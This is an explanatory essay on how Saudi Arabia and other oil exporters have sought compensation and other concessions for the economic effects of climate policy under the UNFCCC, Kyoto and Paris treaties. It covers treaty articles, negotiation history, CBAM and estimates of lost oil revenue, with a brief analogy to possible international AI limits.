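# Oil exporters' demands for compensation for the effects of climate policy, and what they suggest about limits on AI

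## Oil exporters and the UN climate talks

Since the early 1990s, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters have argued in the United Nations climate talks that other countries owe them something for using less oil. When importing countries tax petrol, subsidise electric cars or cap their emissions, they buy less crude, and states that depend on oil sales lose income through decisions they did not make. At first the exporters wanted money for that loss, and later they asked for help in building other industries. Throughout, they have also pressed for weaker climate policy, which would prevent the loss.

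If governments agreed on AI limits, economies that sell chips and computing might resist them, as oil exporters have resisted limits on emissions. "AI limits" here means international restrictions on training advanced AI models or on making, selling or using the chips they need.

### Three treaties and a yearly conference

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Its member states, called parties, agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. The industrialised countries, listed in an annex, agreed to lead in cutting emissions, and the richest of them also agreed to help pay for action elsewhere. Parties outside the annex, including Saudi Arabia, have lighter duties, mainly to report their emissions and draw up national programmes.

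The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions caps for the industrialised countries that ratified it. The caps were designed to bring their combined emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no caps, so Saudi Arabia faced no cuts of its own, but many of its customers did. Saudi Arabia opposed the protocol even before it was drafted. Al-Sarihi's *Saudi Arabia and Climate Change* recounts that the Saudi delegation fought in the last days of the first yearly conference, in 1995, to stop the negotiations from starting.

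Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party, rich or poor, submits a climate plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", and renews it every five years. The common aim is to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each government picks its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The targets can be loose. Saudi Arabia's early plan offered to cut up to 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2030, without defining the baseline for the cut. The plan also included the exporters' complaint about climate policy, by reserving the right to adjust the plan if the agreement put an "abnormal burden" on the Saudi economy.

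The parties meet every year, usually for two weeks in November, at the Conference of the Parties (COP). Delegates first adopt an agenda, then split into small groups that work through it item by item and put square brackets around the words they still dispute. Officials do most of this work, and ministers arrive in the second week to settle what the officials could not. A closing plenary then adopts the texts, nearly always by consensus, which means that no party formally objects. Two standing committees prepare much of the work at a mid-year session in Bonn. The conference is also the governing body of the two later treaties, so it can adopt separate decisions on the same subject under each treaty. At COP28, in Dubai in 2023, it adopted three parallel decisions on the effects of climate policy, the exporters' main concern.

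Most COP decisions set reporting rules, create committees, direct funds and signal where policy is heading, but do not bind governments as a treaty does. Delegates fight over the signals as hard as over the funds. At COP28, governments pledged to transition away from fossil fuels. COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without a comprehensive deal after Saudi Arabia led opposition to naming fossil fuels in the final text, according to Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

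### Response measures and adverse effects

The technical term for the exporters' complaint is the impact of response measures, which are policies that governments adopt to limit climate change. The treaty secretariat's definition, in the UNFCCC's *Impact of implementation of response measures*, covers good and bad effects, both inside the country that acts and beyond its borders, so it includes cleaner air in a town that has closed its coal plant. In the negotiations, though, the term mostly refers to economic harm to other countries. For example, if European governments make petrol so expensive that drivers switch to electric cars, Europe imports less crude, the world price falls slightly, and the Saudi government collects less revenue.

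In the treaty text, "adverse effects" means the physical harm from climate change itself, such as a rising sea making the well water on a Pacific island salty. Exporters' losses come from policies to limit climate change, so the two harms mostly move in opposite directions. Faster cuts in emissions spare the island some flooding but cost the exporter more revenue.

Saudi Arabia is harmed by both climate change and climate policy. Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts (2023), in *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism*, a critical history of Saudi conduct in the talks, note rising temperatures and falling groundwater in the kingdom. They also describe how its delegates blur the line between the two harms. Most governments use "adaptation" to mean protecting people and buildings from extreme weather and rising seas, but Saudi negotiators use it to mean adjusting an economy to a world that buys less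 oil.

### The exporters and their groups

The best-known group of oil exporters is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Its members agree on quotas that set their total oil production, with the aim of keeping prices stable, as the Middle East Institute's *OPEC and OPEC+* (2025) explains. The United Arab Emirates left on 1 May 2026 after nearly 60 years, as reported in JPT's *UAE To Exit OPEC After 60 Years, Citing New Market Reality* (2026). Its exit could reduce OPEC's share of world crude production from 35% to 31%, according to US government data in the Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). The eleven remaining members, listed in Khaleej Times' *Explained*, are Algeria, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela.

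OPEC attends COPs as an observer and does not negotiate. Its members speak as states or through the groups they belong to, such as the Arab Group, in which Saudi Arabia is the most active member. OPEC and the Arab Group share only some members. Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela are in OPEC but not the Arab Group. The Emirates and Qatar (which left OPEC in 2019) are still in the Arab Group, so a government can leave OPEC without changing how it is represented in the climate talks.

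Both sets of countries also belong to the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, with more than 130 members. The group tries to speak on money and fairness for both states that fear for their oil income and island states that fear for their territory. Depledge and her co-authors give two reasons why the other members tolerate Saudi tactics. One is that rich countries have created considerable mistrust by breaking promises over the decades. The other is that Saudi resistance helps some developing countries by shifting the pressure for a rapid transition away from them and back onto industrialised countries.

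Saudi Arabia's status as a developing country is disputed. Luomi (2009), in *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar*, observed that the kingdom's high income per head made the status harder to defend, but that it still had serious development problems, the most pressing being economic diversification. The status matters because the treaties' provisions on response measures mostly concern developing countries.

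Saudi Arabia does much of the work in all these groups. Depledge and colleagues report that its delegates are among the most active in every strand of the talks. Most of them come from the energy ministry, which has close ties to the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. Other governments, at times including the United States, have benefited from objections that the Saudis were willing to raise and take the blame for.

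Scholars differ on how far this has changed. Al-Sarihi saw a move from systematic obstruction to "conditional acceptance", and pointed to the Saudi ratification of the Paris Agreement, a day before it came into force in 2016. Depledge and colleagues read the same date as foot-dragging, and compared it to the kingdom's entry into the UNFCCC, which it delayed until the last moment that still allowed it to take part in the first COP. Late ratification fits both accounts, so it is weak evidence for either. Saudi conduct at COP31 fits the second better, although a government that accepts the treaties on condition that they do not target oil might well have behaved the same way.

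### How much Saudi Arabia depends on oil

Oil brought the Saudi state 446.3 billion riyals ($119 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, or 52 percent of public income, according to finance ministry figures reported by Muser Press. Al-Sarihi, writing some years earlier, put the share at over 60 percent. The government has become less dependent on oil, but it still has a great deal to lose because oil provides about half its income.

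The average hides a sharp drop in Saudi oil revenue in the third quarter. The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q1 of FY 2026* (2026) lists 144.7 billion riyals from oil and 116.3 billion from other sources. Its *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q2 of FY 2026* (2026) lists 185.1 billion and 153.7 billion. Subtracting both quarters from the nine-month total leaves only about 116 billion riyals of oil revenue for the third. Non-oil revenue, at roughly 140 billion riyals, exceeded oil revenue that quarter for the first time since 2020. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026) presents this as progress in diversification, and some of it is. But non-oil revenue was also lower than in the second quarter, so the change owed more to the drop in oil revenue than to growth in other revenue.

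The budget also does not capture everything that oil earns. The treasury receives royalties, taxes and dividends from Aramco, and these do not necessarily follow the company's profits. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026) reports that Aramco's net income rose 34.2 percent over the nine months, while the government's oil revenue fell 1.3 percent.

Measured by output, the Saudi economy looks less dependent on oil. Non-oil activities made up 55 percent of real GDP in 2025, up from 45 percent in 2016, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Vision 2030, his plan to reduce the country's reliance on oil. The remaining 45 percent includes government services as well as oil, because Saudi statisticians count those services separately. Non-oil activities still depend partly on oil, since state spending supports a good part of them and oil pays for about half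 of that spending.

The share has since reached a record 57.7 percent, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Again, most of the rise came from the fall in oil activity. 刘's *沙特2027年预算出炉* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Saudi budget statement, reports that oil activity fell 14.6 percent over the first three quarters of 2026, while non-oil activity grew 1.8 percent. That growth alone would have raised the share by less than half a percentage point.

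War caused the slump. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran has since blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. In July Yemen's civil war resumed, and the Houthi movement began attacking Saudi oil facilities and tankers in the Red Sea, Saudi Arabia's alternative export route. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia faces economic contraction as war woes mount* (2026) reported that in October the International Monetary Fund forecast a 3.3 percent fall in Saudi GDP for 2026, after growth of 4.6 percent the year before. The Saudi government expects a smaller fall of 2.1 percent, and a budget deficit for the year of 245 billion riyals, or 4.9 percent of GDP.

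This loss shows how quickly trouble in the oil trade reaches the Saudi budget, although none of it comes from climate policy. It may also harden the Saudi position in the talks. Anna Jacobs, a security analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute, told AFP that the war would make the kingdom rely on oil more heavily and for longer, because the attacks had hit tourism, aviation and hospitality, the industries meant to replace it.

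### How the demand changed

In the 1990s and early 2000s Saudi Arabia called for compensation for the oil revenue it would lose as other countries decarbonised. From the mid-2000s, according to Depledge and colleagues, it asked instead for financial help with economic diversification, meaning the development of income from sources other than oil and gas. Diversification was already under discussion by then. The UNFCCC lists a workshop in Tehran in October 2003 on what developing countries needed in order to diversify and how rich countries might support them. But Luomi still counted compensation among the four pillars of the Saudi position in 2009, along with preserving oil revenue, avoiding commitments and acquiring technology. More recently Saudi Arabia has promoted carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and buries it, and would let customers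 go on burning oil and gas. The country pushed for the technology again at COP31. Exporters have also joined other developing countries in complaining about climate policies that work through trade, such as the European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement. In June 2026 the parties held a technical event in Bonn on cross-border impacts of this kind, under the heading of response measures.

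## The treaty articles on response measures and what exporters obtained from them

Five articles in the three climate treaties deal with response measures, and none obliges a government to pay an oil exporter for lost revenue. Exporters tried to write such a duty into the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Four weeks before governments adopted the protocol, the draft included a compensation fund in square brackets, but the final text did not. The exporters got weaker wording instead, and over the next three decades they used it to obtain reporting rules, a clause in a small fund and a forum with its own committee of experts.

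### What the articles require

The articles differ in which parties have a duty and in how much those parties must do.

| Article | Parties with the duty | What they must do | Mention of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC 4.8 | All | Give full consideration to what actions are necessary | Funding and insurance, as possible actions |
| UNFCCC 4.10 | All | Take vulnerable economies into consideration | None |
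| Kyoto 2.3 | Industrialised | Strive to minimise harm from their climate policies | None |
| Kyoto 3.14 | Industrialised | Strive to minimise harm from meeting their emissions caps | Funding and insurance, as topics for a later meeting |
| Paris 4.15 | All | Take the concerns of affected economies into consideration | None |

The exporters' case starts from Article 4.8, which covers harm from climate change and harm from climate policy in the same sentence. The article lists nine kinds of developing country whose needs deserve particular attention, including small islands and countries prone to natural disasters. Item h covers countries that depend heavily on income from producing, processing and exporting fossil fuels, or on consuming them.

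The verb "shall" makes the duty binding, but the duty is only to consider the exporters' problem. A government that studied it carefully and concluded that it needed to do nothing would have complied. The treaty's rules on adaptation are much firmer. Under Article 4.4, the richest industrialised countries "shall also assist" particularly vulnerable developing countries in meeting the costs of adapting to climate change. The negotiators of 1992 included a duty to pay for damage from the climate but not for damage from climate policy, which makes it hard to read a right to compensation into Article 4.8.

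Article 4.10 does not mention money, but it covers more countries. It refers to parties in general, "particularly" developing ones, so an industrialised exporter such as Norway or Australia could invoke it too. It also covers countries that would have serious difficulty switching away from fossil fuels.

The two Kyoto articles, 2.3 and 3.14, come closer to regulating what governments do. Suppose a government that wants to cut emissions can either tax all fuels by their carbon content, which hits coal hardest, or tax petrol alone, which hits only oil. If it chose the petrol tax, an exporter could reasonably demand to know why. But the articles only require governments to strive to minimize the harm, so a fall in Saudi oil revenue would not prove a breach or entitle the exporter to compensation.

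The Paris Agreement again requires governments only to consider the harm from their climate policies. It drops the aim of minimising that harm. The duty applies to more governments than Kyoto's did, because it also covers developing countries. Article 4.15 applies to a Chinese policy to replace petrol cars as well as to a German one.

### The compensation fund of 1997

The 1995 decision that launched the Kyoto negotiations required negotiators to be guided by the needs of the countries covered by Articles 4.8 and 4.10. Exporters used this requirement to ask for money. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000) follows their proposal from draft to draft. Depledge had watched the negotiations and wrote the history under contract to the treaty secretariat.

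Kuwait and Nigeria made the most ambitious proposal. Their text, printed in the UNFCCC's *Framework Compilation of Proposals from Parties for the Elements of a Protocol* (1997), would have given every developing country a legal claim against the industrialised parties for export income lost because of the protocol. The claim would have covered fossil fuels, other raw materials and manufactured goods. A country would estimate what the lost exports would have earned without the protocol, then subtract the cost of producing and shipping them. For example, a country that would have sold another 100 million barrels of oil in a year at $20 each, after spending $5 a barrel on production and shipping, could claim $1.5 billion for that year.

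The formula was generous to the claimant. It made no deduction for unsold oil, which the country would still have in the ground to sell later. Kuwait and Nigeria also wanted "loss of income" to be "liberally interpreted", so a lower price on the barrels the country did sell would probably have counted too.

Liability was to be joint and several, so a claimant could demand the whole sum from any one industrialised party. Kuwait, for example, could have claimed the full amount from Germany up to six years after the year in question, and Germany would have had to seek shares from the United States, Japan and the other industrialised parties.

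The two governments also wanted importers to supply the evidence. By 15 April each year, every industrialised party would file a signed certificate estimating its imports from developing countries and how much the protocol had changed them. If parties responsible for 10 percent or more of industrialised parties' emissions missed a year's filing, or failed to keep adequate climate policies in force, the protocol's caps would expire. The United States alone emitted far more than 10 percent, so the caps could have ended for every party if it missed one filing.

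Iran proposed a compensation fund, an annex naming the countries entitled to help, and a study of the effects of every proposed response measure. A much shorter submission from the G77 and China called for a "concrete compensation mechanism" for the developing countries covered by Article 4.8, which made the exporters' demand the formal position of the developing world.

Depledge does not explain why the other members agreed. The wording probably made agreement easier, since Article 4.8 covers many of them and the sentence did not mention oil. Some countries outside OPEC were also worried about the side effects of climate policy. In March 1996, India, South Korea and Uganda had joined Kuwait and Nigeria in calling for an assessment of those effects.

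OPEC members also had the staff to write legal text. *An Analysis of the Role of OPEC as a G77 Member* (Dessai, 2004), a report for the conservation group WWF, found that they gave the G77 a large team of experienced lawyers and negotiators. The report draws on ten confidential interviews, mostly with G77 delegates. It also collects published accounts that Don Pearlman, a Washington lawyer who lobbied against climate policy, drafted amendments for Gulf delegations. Those accounts concern scientific reports and voting rules, so they do not show who drafted the compensation clause.

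### From a fund to a duty to "strive"

The exporters soon began to ask for less. In the summer of 1997 Saudi Arabia indicated that it might accept a general clause on compensation, with the details to follow once the protocol was in force. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, left compensation out of his own draft that October. He proposed only that industrialised countries report the likely effects of their policies on developing countries and try to keep those effects small.

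The G77 and China answered with a new text, which reached the Kyoto conference as a bracketed paragraph in the draft of 12 November, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1997). They proposed that the conference set up a fund to compensate developing countries that might suffer "social, environmental and/or economic loss" from the emissions caps. The paragraph no longer included lawsuits, joint liability or any method of calculation, and it did not specify the contributors or the amount. Depledge notes that, according to a footnote in the draft, the last preparatory session had run out of time to discuss it.

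At Kyoto, Estrada asked an Iranian delegate, Mohamad Reza Salamat, to look for a compromise. Salamat reported on 5 December that the industrialised countries had offered no text and that the United States wanted to stop discussing the subject. The next day he brought a version based on wording from Uganda and Zimbabwe. The American delegation saw "no potential for possible agreement on this entire issue", and Poland, among others, wanted the paragraph deleted. Estrada kept the paragraph but removed its reference to compensation. He told the conference that the reference could return if there was consensus on it, but there was no consensus.

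Depledge records the refusal but not the industrialised countries' reasons, though the drafts suggest some. Kuwait and Nigeria had asked for uncapped payments for losses measured against a hypothetical future. The shorter version would still have committed industrialised countries to paying in principle before anyone knew how much they would owe. Each country's bill would also have grown as it cut its oil use further, so the fund would have made ambitious climate policy more expensive.

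The last dispute over the paragraph was among developing countries. Salamat's text covered only the countries listed in Article 4.8. On 9 December, Bangladesh, Burkina Faso and Mauritania objected that it omitted the least developed countries, which the treaty covers separately in Article 4.9. Kuwait and Nigeria asked for more time to consider this. Estrada suspended the meeting and then added the least developed countries, and the conference adopted the paragraph as Article 3.14. The exporters therefore had to share the clause, which they had initiated, with a large group of much poorer countries.

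Negotiators softened Article 2.3 in a similar way. The G77 and China first wanted industrialised countries to "ensure" that their policies had no adverse impacts on developing countries. Estrada suggested that they "minimize" the effects. The G77 and China countered with "avoid", and the industrialised countries with "taking into account". The final text returned to "minimize" and added "strive to" before the duty to act.

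Exporters kept some useful wording. The G77's list of relevant harms, which includes effects on international trade, survived almost unchanged. So did a sentence that Estrada had added to meet oil exporters' concerns, which allowed later meetings to take further action. Article 3.14 had a stronger version, which required the first meeting of the Kyoto parties to consider what actions were necessary, with funding, insurance and technology transfer among the topics.

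In the same draft, the G77 and China had made a more successful proposal for a clean development fund, paid for by industrialised countries that missed their targets. It became the Clean Development Mechanism, which let industrialised countries pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own caps. Industrialised countries therefore benefited from paying, whereas the compensation fund would have gained them only the exporters' consent.

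### Marrakech and the Special Climate Change Fund

Exporters then had to convert the duty to consider funding into actual funding. Their best result came at COP7 in Marrakech in 2001, where governments settled the detailed rules for the Kyoto Protocol. Decision 5/CP.7 set out a programme of work on Article 4.8. The UNFCCC lists a workshop on modelling the losses in May 2002 and one on insurance against them in May 2003, a few months before the Tehran workshop on diversification.

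The Marrakech package also gave "strive" some practical meaning. Each industrialised party had to explain in its yearly Kyoto report how it was trying to minimise the harm. The richest had to give priority to certain actions, including cooperating on carbon capture and storage and helping fossil fuel exporters diversify their economies. The parties decided to write guidelines to help determine whether industrialised countries were striving, according to the text published by the UNFCCC. Developing countries could submit information on their needs, and the richest countries had to support them in preparing it.

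These were real duties, but they only required governments to describe what they were doing. A government could meet the reporting rule with a few paragraphs on its aid programme, and the rule set no minimum for how much it should do. Five years after Marrakech, experts met in Abu Dhabi to discuss how countries should report under Article 3.14.

The Special Climate Change Fund, also created at Marrakech, gave exporters a possible source of money. Governments gave it four purposes: adaptation, technology transfer, cleaner practices in sectors such as energy and transport, and economic diversification in the countries named in item h of Article 4.8. It was the first climate fund whose mandate included aid to oil exporters. But contributions were voluntary, and the donors were the governments that had refused compensation at Kyoto.

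At COP9 in Milan in 2003, the parties had to decide how to use the fund. Countries exposed to storms and drought wanted it for adaptation, and exporters wanted diversification to have equal standing. The conference gave adaptation top priority, called technology transfer essential too, and postponed its guidance on the other two purposes. In interviews the following year, Dessai found that other G77 delegates resented the exporters for tying progress on adaptation to progress on response measures.

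The parties later issued guidance on diversification, but donors did not provide money for it. The Global Environment Facility, the international fund that manages the Special Climate Change Fund, has run it as two programmes, one for adaptation and one for technology transfer. It is not known to have paid for diversification in any oil-exporting country. The exporters had won eligibility for support, but this was worth little because the donors decide what the fund supports.

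### The forum and the Katowice Committee

Exporters had little prospect of money, so they concentrated on getting a permanent place to discuss response measures. At COP17 in Durban in 2011, the parties set up a forum on the impact of the implementation of response measures. It met during the regular negotiating sessions and held workshops on economic modelling, diversification and worker retraining. At COP18 in Doha in 2012, the parties adopted a decision on an economic diversification initiative.

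In 2018, at COP24 in Katowice, Poland, the parties made the forum serve all three treaties and gave it a technical body, the Katowice Committee of Experts on the Impacts of the Implementation of Response Measures. The committee has 14 members, most from the United Nations' regional groups. It first met in June 2019 and has usually met twice a year since. It commissions case studies, runs training and makes recommendations, which the parties may adopt or ignore.

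The events listed by the UNFCCC show that, as these bodies grew, their discussions moved well beyond oil revenue. In 2018 the secretariat organised workshops in Bahrain and South Africa with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. More recent events have covered decent jobs, low-emission transport, and the effects of climate policy on women, young people and Indigenous peoples. This breadth has given many other countries a reason to support the forum. It has also made the forum less useful for pressing a claim about oil, because the concerns of coal miners in Poland or bus manufacturers in Ghana now have as much standing there as those of the Saudi treasury.

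The work on measuring the effects of response measures is the closest link to the original claim for compensation. In March 2026 officials in Accra practised using economic models to assess these effects, and a second training workshop followed in South Korea in April. A government that can calculate its losses from foreign climate policy has a better argument in the talks, even if no institution will compensate it.

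At COP29 in Baku, parties adopted the current workplan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The UNFCCC's *Outcomes of COP 30 in Belém and Activities of the KCI* (2026) describes how they agreed a year later to carry it out. The first year had seven activities, three at the June session and four in November. The parties also agreed to hold a two-day global dialogue every year from 2026 to 2029, after dialogues in Accra and Istanbul, and asked the Katowice Committee to work with another expert group on helping countries report the effects of response measures. The programme consists of meetings, studies and training, with no new payments to exporters.

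### Carbon border charges bring in India and China

For most of this history, the largest developing countries had little reason of their own to care about lost oil revenue. India and China import most of their oil, so they gain when climate policy elsewhere lowers the price.

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) gave them a direct stake in response measures. It puts a charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, based on the carbon emitted in producing them. If making a tonne of Indian steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne, the charge can reach €160 once the scheme applies in full, less any carbon price already paid in India. The EU began applying the charge in 2026 and is phasing it in over several years.

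European governments defend the border charge as a way to protect their climate policy. Their steelmakers pay for emissions, and without the charge they would lose orders to foreign mills that do not pay, so emissions would move abroad instead of falling. Critics in developing countries see the charge as protectionism and as a way to make their countries pay for a problem that industrialised countries caused.

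The old treaty texts fit this complaint fairly well, since CBAM is itself a response measure. Item h of Article 4.8 covers economies that depend on consuming fossil fuels and energy-intensive products, as well as those that export oil. Article 3.5 of the UNFCCC warns against climate measures that amount to arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The phrase "effects on international trade", which the G77 and China wrote into Kyoto's Article 2.3, applies very directly. At COP29 in 2024, China asked for a separate agenda item on such trade measures, on behalf of a group that also includes Brazil, India and South Africa.

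This put powerful countries alongside the oil exporters, though not necessarily in support of the exporters' own demand. India and China want the EU to change or drop its charge, and a fund to compensate Saudi Arabia for unsold oil would not help them. But because both complaints come under the same heading in the negotiations, oil exporters can now present response measures as a problem of trade and fairness for the whole developing world.

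The wider coalition has not made agreement easier. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the parties at COP31 in Antalya failed to reach consensus on the response measures forum. The parties also failed to agree on the main political text, which many developing countries had been willing to accept despite thinking it weak on trade measures such as CBAM. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that supports developing countries' positions, and they blame the EU's insistence on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. The AFP report on the same conference focused on Saudi opposition to that reference.

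The forum still exists, and the parties had already approved its workplan and yearly dialogues. But the failure may disrupt its work, because under the Belém decisions the forum is supposed to choose at each COP what it will do the following year.

### Saudi Arabia's reading and the Court's opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, what duties governments have to protect the climate and what legal consequences they face if they cause it significant harm. In its written statement to the court, Saudi Arabia (2024) set out its view of the response measures articles in unusual detail.

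Saudi Arabia's statement starts from the balance in the treaties between cutting emissions and economic development. Saudi Arabia argues that countries that industrialised late and still depend on fossil fuels need room to develop and must rely on their natural resources to do so. It cites states' sovereignty over those resources, which the General Assembly proclaimed in 1962. It then adds dependence on fossil fuels to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states must act on climate change but some must do more than others. Countries are usually asked to do less because they have emitted little in the past or have little money. On the Saudi reading, a country's role also depends on how much it relies on fossil fuels, so a rich exporter could claim special treatment as well.

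The statement overstates Article 4.8. It first describes the article accurately, as a duty to consider what actions are necessary, but in the next paragraph it says that states must "minimize negative impacts" on countries that depend on fossil fuels. The footnote supporting this claim quotes Article 4.8, which contains no such duty. The nearest equivalent, in the Kyoto Protocol, applies only to industrialised countries, which need only strive to meet it. The passages on Articles 4.8 and 4.10 present the articles as a reason for other governments to take care over how they cut emissions, and do not request compensation. This is a more modest use of the articles than Kuwait and Nigeria had in mind in 1997.

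The response measures articles were part of Saudi Arabia's larger argument that the Court should look only at the climate treaties when deciding what states must do. Those treaties suit an exporter for other reasons too. They let each government choose its own target under the Paris Agreement. They also count emissions in the country that burns the fuel, so Saudi oil burned in a Japanese car appears in Japan's figures. The statement notes that a country's inventory covers emissions within its own territory.

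In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court rejected that argument, which several high-emitting countries had made. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the judges drew on a wider body of international law and did not accept that the climate treaties take precedence over it. An exporter therefore cannot rely on the balance struck in those treaties to escape duties under other international law, such as the general duty not to cause significant harm to the environment of other states.

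The opinion gave exporters no help with compensation either. The two questions put to the Court (United Nations, 2025) concerned harm from emissions and the states and peoples who suffer from it, particularly small islands. Neither covered revenue lost to climate policy. Articles 4.8, 4.10 and 4.15 remain in force, unchanged. But the Court also found that a state may commit a wrongful act, for which it can owe reparation, if it fails to take appropriate action against emissions, including through its production of fossil fuels. The opinion is not binding, and a claimant would still have to prove the breach and the damage. Oil producers had presented themselves as the injured party for three decades, but the opinion gives island states a legal argument for seeking payment from them.

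## How lost oil revenue is estimated

An exporter that demands compensation has to estimate the revenue it lost to climate policy. Kuwait and Nigeria's 1997 proposal only outlined a method. Economists have since estimated what the Kyoto Protocol and later climate policies would cost OPEC, and their estimates range from a loss of more than $100 billion a year to a gain. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much oil OPEC would have sold without climate policy and whether it would pump less when demand fell.

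### The calculation

An economist starts by choosing a baseline, the course that oil demand and prices would take without climate policy. Many borrow one from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly oil-importing countries. The economist then adds the policy to a model of the energy market or the whole economy, usually as a tax on carbon high enough to meet an emissions cap. Solving the model gives a new oil price and a new quantity of exports, at which supply again matches demand. The last step is a subtraction:

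loss = (baseline price × baseline exports) − (policy price × policy exports)

For illustration, a country that exports 7 million barrels a day at $80 each earns about $204 billion a year. If climate policy abroad cuts its exports to 6.3 million barrels a day and the price to $70, its income falls to about $161 billion, a loss of $43 billion. About $20 billion of that loss comes from the barrels it no longer sells, and the other $23 billion comes from the lower price on the barrels it still sells. An exporter can therefore lose a lot of money even if its customers buy only slightly less.

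Now suppose the exporters respond by cutting output. This country's exports fall to 6 million barrels a day, the price rises to $90, and the loss shrinks to about $7 billion. Or suppose they do not cut output, but the economist had expected the price without climate policy to be $100 instead of $80. The loss is then about $95 billion, although the country still earns $161 billion.

The formula measures lost revenue, which can differ from the harm to an exporter. It leaves out the pumping costs that the exporter saves and, like Kuwait and Nigeria's method, the value of the oil left unsold. But the exporter may also pay more for imported steel and machinery if their makers face a carbon price. Some economists therefore estimate the effect on GDP or consumption, so their results are hard to compare with OPEC's claims about revenue.

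### OPEC's $63 billion

At COP6 in The Hague in 2000, OPEC's secretary general, Rilwanu Lukman, warned that the Kyoto Protocol would cost its members tens of billions of dollars a year and force huge cuts in health care and education. He attributed the estimate to independent studies, but the best-known figure, $63 billion a year, came from OPEC's own World Energy Model.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, traced that figure to an assumption about output. According to *Effect of mitigation on oil prices and oil exporters’ revenues*, part of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, OPEC's modellers assumed that the group would keep production at the baseline level even as demand fell. The surplus oil lowered the price, and members lost about 10 percent of GDP. If OPEC instead cut supply in line with demand, the modelled loss was 2 percent.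 The loss was also substantially smaller in a scenario where other large producers, including those of the former Soviet Union, joined OPEC in supporting the price.

OPEC officials sometimes used a smaller number. Shokri Ghanem, the secretariat's director of research and lead author of a 1999 paper based on the model, told a workshop in Vienna that October to expect a loss of $23 billion a year, the trade magazine OGJ (1999) reported. He assumed that industrialised countries would meet their Kyoto targets with carbon taxes, and that these would cut their oil demand by 6.5 million barrels a day by 2010.

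In *Will OPEC lose from the Kyoto Protocol?* (2004), Barnett, Dessai and Webber reviewed the models behind such forecasts, which they believed OPEC was using to argue covertly for compensation. Dessai's report for WWF summarizes their review and lists over a dozen assumptions that explain why some models predicted serious losses and others almost none. Several of these assumptions raised OPEC's figure.

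One assumption that raised estimates of lost revenue was a high baseline for emissions. Kyoto's caps were fixed amounts, so higher expected emissions meant a larger cut. A country with a cap of 95 units must cut 15 if it is expected to emit 110 without the cap, but 30 if it is expected to emit 125. In the model, the larger cut takes far more oil off the market.

OPEC's modellers assumed that governments would meet their caps only by reducing carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol covered six gases, so a government could capture methane from landfills and cut petrol use by less. Most of the studies predated the Marrakech rules of 2001 and included little emissions trading and no credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils. They also assumed that the United States would take part, which it did not.

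These criticisms are strong because they concern what the protocol required and who joined it. The reviewers also questioned whether OPEC would lose anything, partly because a cartel can restrict supply to support the price. That argument is weaker because it depends on how buyers and rival producers would react, which other economists modelled quite differently.

### Other estimates of Kyoto's cost

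The IPCC's *Petroleum and Natural Gas*, from its 2001 assessment, draws on a survey by Pershing to compare six models' estimates of oil exporters' losses. OPEC's model did not give the largest loss. The losses below are for 2010, relative to a baseline without the Kyoto Protocol.

| Model | No emissions trading | Trading among industrialised countries | Global trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Cubed | 25% of oil revenue | 13% of oil revenue | 7% of oil revenue |
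| OPEC's model | 17% of revenue | 10% of revenue | 8% of revenue |
| CLIMOX | No estimate | 10% of some exporters' revenue | No estimate |
| GREEN | 3% of real income | "Substantially reduced" | No estimate |
| MS-MRT | 1.39% of welfare | 1.15% of welfare | 0.36% of welfare |
| GTEM | 0.2% of GDP | Under 0.05% of GDP | No estimate |

The rows measure different things for different countries. GTEM's tiny losses are for Mexico and Indonesia, which depended much less on oil than Kuwait did. But in every row with more than one figure, trading reduces the loss. A government facing expensive emissions cuts at home can pay for cheaper ones elsewhere, such as the closure of an old coal plant, so less of the total reduction comes from oil.

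G-Cubed, a model built by economists outside OPEC, gave the largest loss of revenue, 25 percent. In that estimate the oil price fell by 17 percent, which implies that OPEC would also have sold about 10 percent fewer barrels. The IPCC pointed out that market forces had moved the price by considerably more than 17 percent over the previous 30 years.

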